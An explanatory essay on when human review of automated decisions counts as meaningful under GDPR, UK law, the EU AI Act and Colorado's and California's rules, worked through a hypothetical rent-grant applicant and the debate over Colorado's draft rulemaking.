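Suppose a city offers emergency grants to people who are behind on their rent. Software trained on past cases gives Daniel's application 41 points, below the 50 needed. A clerk sees the score and presses "confirm" after ten seconds. A second clerk, who has the power to award the grant, spends 15 minutes reading the file for an identical application and agrees with the score.

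| Law | Clerk who confirms in ten seconds | Clerk who studies the file and agrees |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated | Probably not solely automated |
| UK act | No meaningful human involvement | Meaningful human involvement |
| EU AI Act | High-risk use | High-risk use |
| Colorado's act | Presumed material influence | Presumed, but the city could rebut it |
| California's regulations | No human involvement | Human involvement |

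Daniel's case meets nearly every trigger, but he can get a human review in only some places. In Britain he could demand human intervention. In an EU country, the city would need a law authorising the automated refusal, and that law would determine whether he could ask a person to reconsider it. Without such a law, the refusal would breach Article 22 of the GDPR. From December 2027 the AI Act would also require the city to assign a competent overseer, but it would not entitle Daniel to have the overseer look at his case.

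In Colorado, the answer depends partly on draft rules. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposes to presume material influence if a score concerns the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it, and the outcome matches it. The first clerk did nothing that would rebut this presumption. Daniel would still have to show that the city is a deployer, and the city could argue that review is not "commercially reasonable", although that standard fits businesses better than welfare offices. California's privacy regulations would not help him, because they cover neither cities nor public benefits.

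A reviewer's authority to change the outcome matters as much as the time she spends on it. If the second clerk studied the file for an hour but was not allowed to depart from the score, she would fail California's test, and the decision would still count as solely automated under the European guidelines. Australia's assessment delegates are likewise not allowed to depart from the score when they set funding levels for home care.

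The second clerk's case would also be less clear in the EU if a company outside the city produced the score. If her colleagues followed the score in nearly every case, a court could find that the city draws strongly on it, as in SCHUFA. Her careful reading would be good evidence of how she made one decision, but it would only weakly indicate how the office normally works.

### How much influence counts in Colorado

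The Department of Law offered two readings of "de minimis" in August 2026. Under the first, a factor with more than a trifling effect is not de minimis, even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, software's output may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The department chose the second reading for its revised draft in October, according to Crenshaw (2026), who supported that choice when writing to the department for the US Chamber of Commerce.

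The choice of reading could exclude many decisions. For example, a landlord might award up to 80 points for income and references, which staff check, and up to 20 for a software score, and require 75 points in total. An applicant with 62 points from staff gets the flat if the software adds 15 but not if it adds five. The landlord could argue that the software is de minimis because staff can award four times as many points. But the software determines the outcome for everyone to whom staff give between 55 and 74 points. The first reading fits the statute better, since the statute excludes only "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses", and these don't include a score that can determine whether someone gets a home.

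EPIC and its allies called the draft rules a positive step, but Kara Williams, an EPIC lawyer, told the October hearing that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. The landlord, for example, could do so because he designs the points system and holds all the evidence about how he uses it.

The Chamber's best argument is Crenshaw's objection that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same answer as the software on independent grounds. The problem is real. If software and a reviewer are each right about 90% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if neither influences the other. Better software and better reviewers would agree more often, so the presumption would apply to more decisions. Crenshaw adds that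 companies will have less reason to pay for human review if it earns them so little credit.

But automation bias also produces agreement, and an applicant can't tell from outside whether the reviewer judged the case independently. The company can find out by having reviewers record their own view before they see the score, so it is reasonable to make the company produce the evidence. The October draft lets deployers rebut the presumption with proof of independent review, consistently applied cut-offs or other records from the time of the decision. The Chamber would rather drop the matching outcome as a trigger and ask whether the reviewer had authority, relevant knowledge and independent information. Those are good questions, but they don't settle who has to prove the answers.

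Crenshaw also wants the department to confirm that the act does not cover fixed if-then rules, because they involve no discretion. A company that applies a published income limit can fairly complain about extra paperwork, but the exclusion would also cover simple formulas like the one behind Robodebt.

### What reviewers must do, and what it costs

Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers would not be allowed to steer or retaliate against the reviewer. Where possible, the refusal would be on hold until the review was finished, and the applicant would have an answer within 45 days. The deployer would have to record when the review took place,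 what evidence the reviewer had and the reasons for the decision.

The draft also makes "commercially reasonable" more precise. Regulators would weigh the harm and whether it is reversible against the review's cost and the deployer's size. They would presume that review is reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. One example is a company declining to renew a tenant's lease because its software counted violations the tenant had already been cleared of. The reviewer must look at the tenant's evidence, since rerunning the software on the same data would repeat the mistake.

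In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer need only check that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. This is adequate for a shop card, but the same review in home care would allow the nominal appeal in Joan's case, where the department checked only that the points added up.

Crenshaw argues that the October version still requires more than the statute does. The Chamber's letter describes the statute as requiring only a trained person with authority to override the decision, which leaves out the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software. The Chamber's objection is stronger where the draft adds duties that the statute doesn't mention, such as the reviewer's independence from the original decision-maker. A small employer may have only one person who understands the job, although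 the words "where feasible" in the August draft would help.

The two sides also disagree about what people should learn before they ask for review. Crenshaw says that disclosing final scores could expose trade secrets and help fraudsters, and that naming every source of data may be impossible for companies with many suppliers. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student whose comment appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, gives the best reason for detail. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but if she learns that the record showed four months of relevant experience when the job required twelve, she can check whether the record is wrong. She needs a specific reason to do this, but not necessarily the name of every data broker, so regulators could meet part of the Chamber's objection without weakening the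 review.

Nobody has published a good estimate of the cost. The Chamber complains that the department provided no quantitative analysis, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also object to the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws. The reviewers' time is fairly easy to estimate. If a company refuses 10,000 people a year, 5% of them ask for review and each review takes 40 minutes, the reviews would take about 333 hours, or nine weeks of one person's work. Reviewing every refusal would take about 6,700 hours, or four full-time staff. New notices, records and data systems would add to the cost in either case.

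The timetable is the easiest part of the dispute to settle. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* confirms that the office must adopt rules before 1 January 2027, which leaves companies little time to read the final version. The Chamber wants a delay but would otherwise accept staged dates that put the duties with the greatest impact first, including human review. The attorney general could therefore enforce the right to review from January 2027, starting with housing and other basic needs, and give companies longer to trace the source of their suppliers' data.
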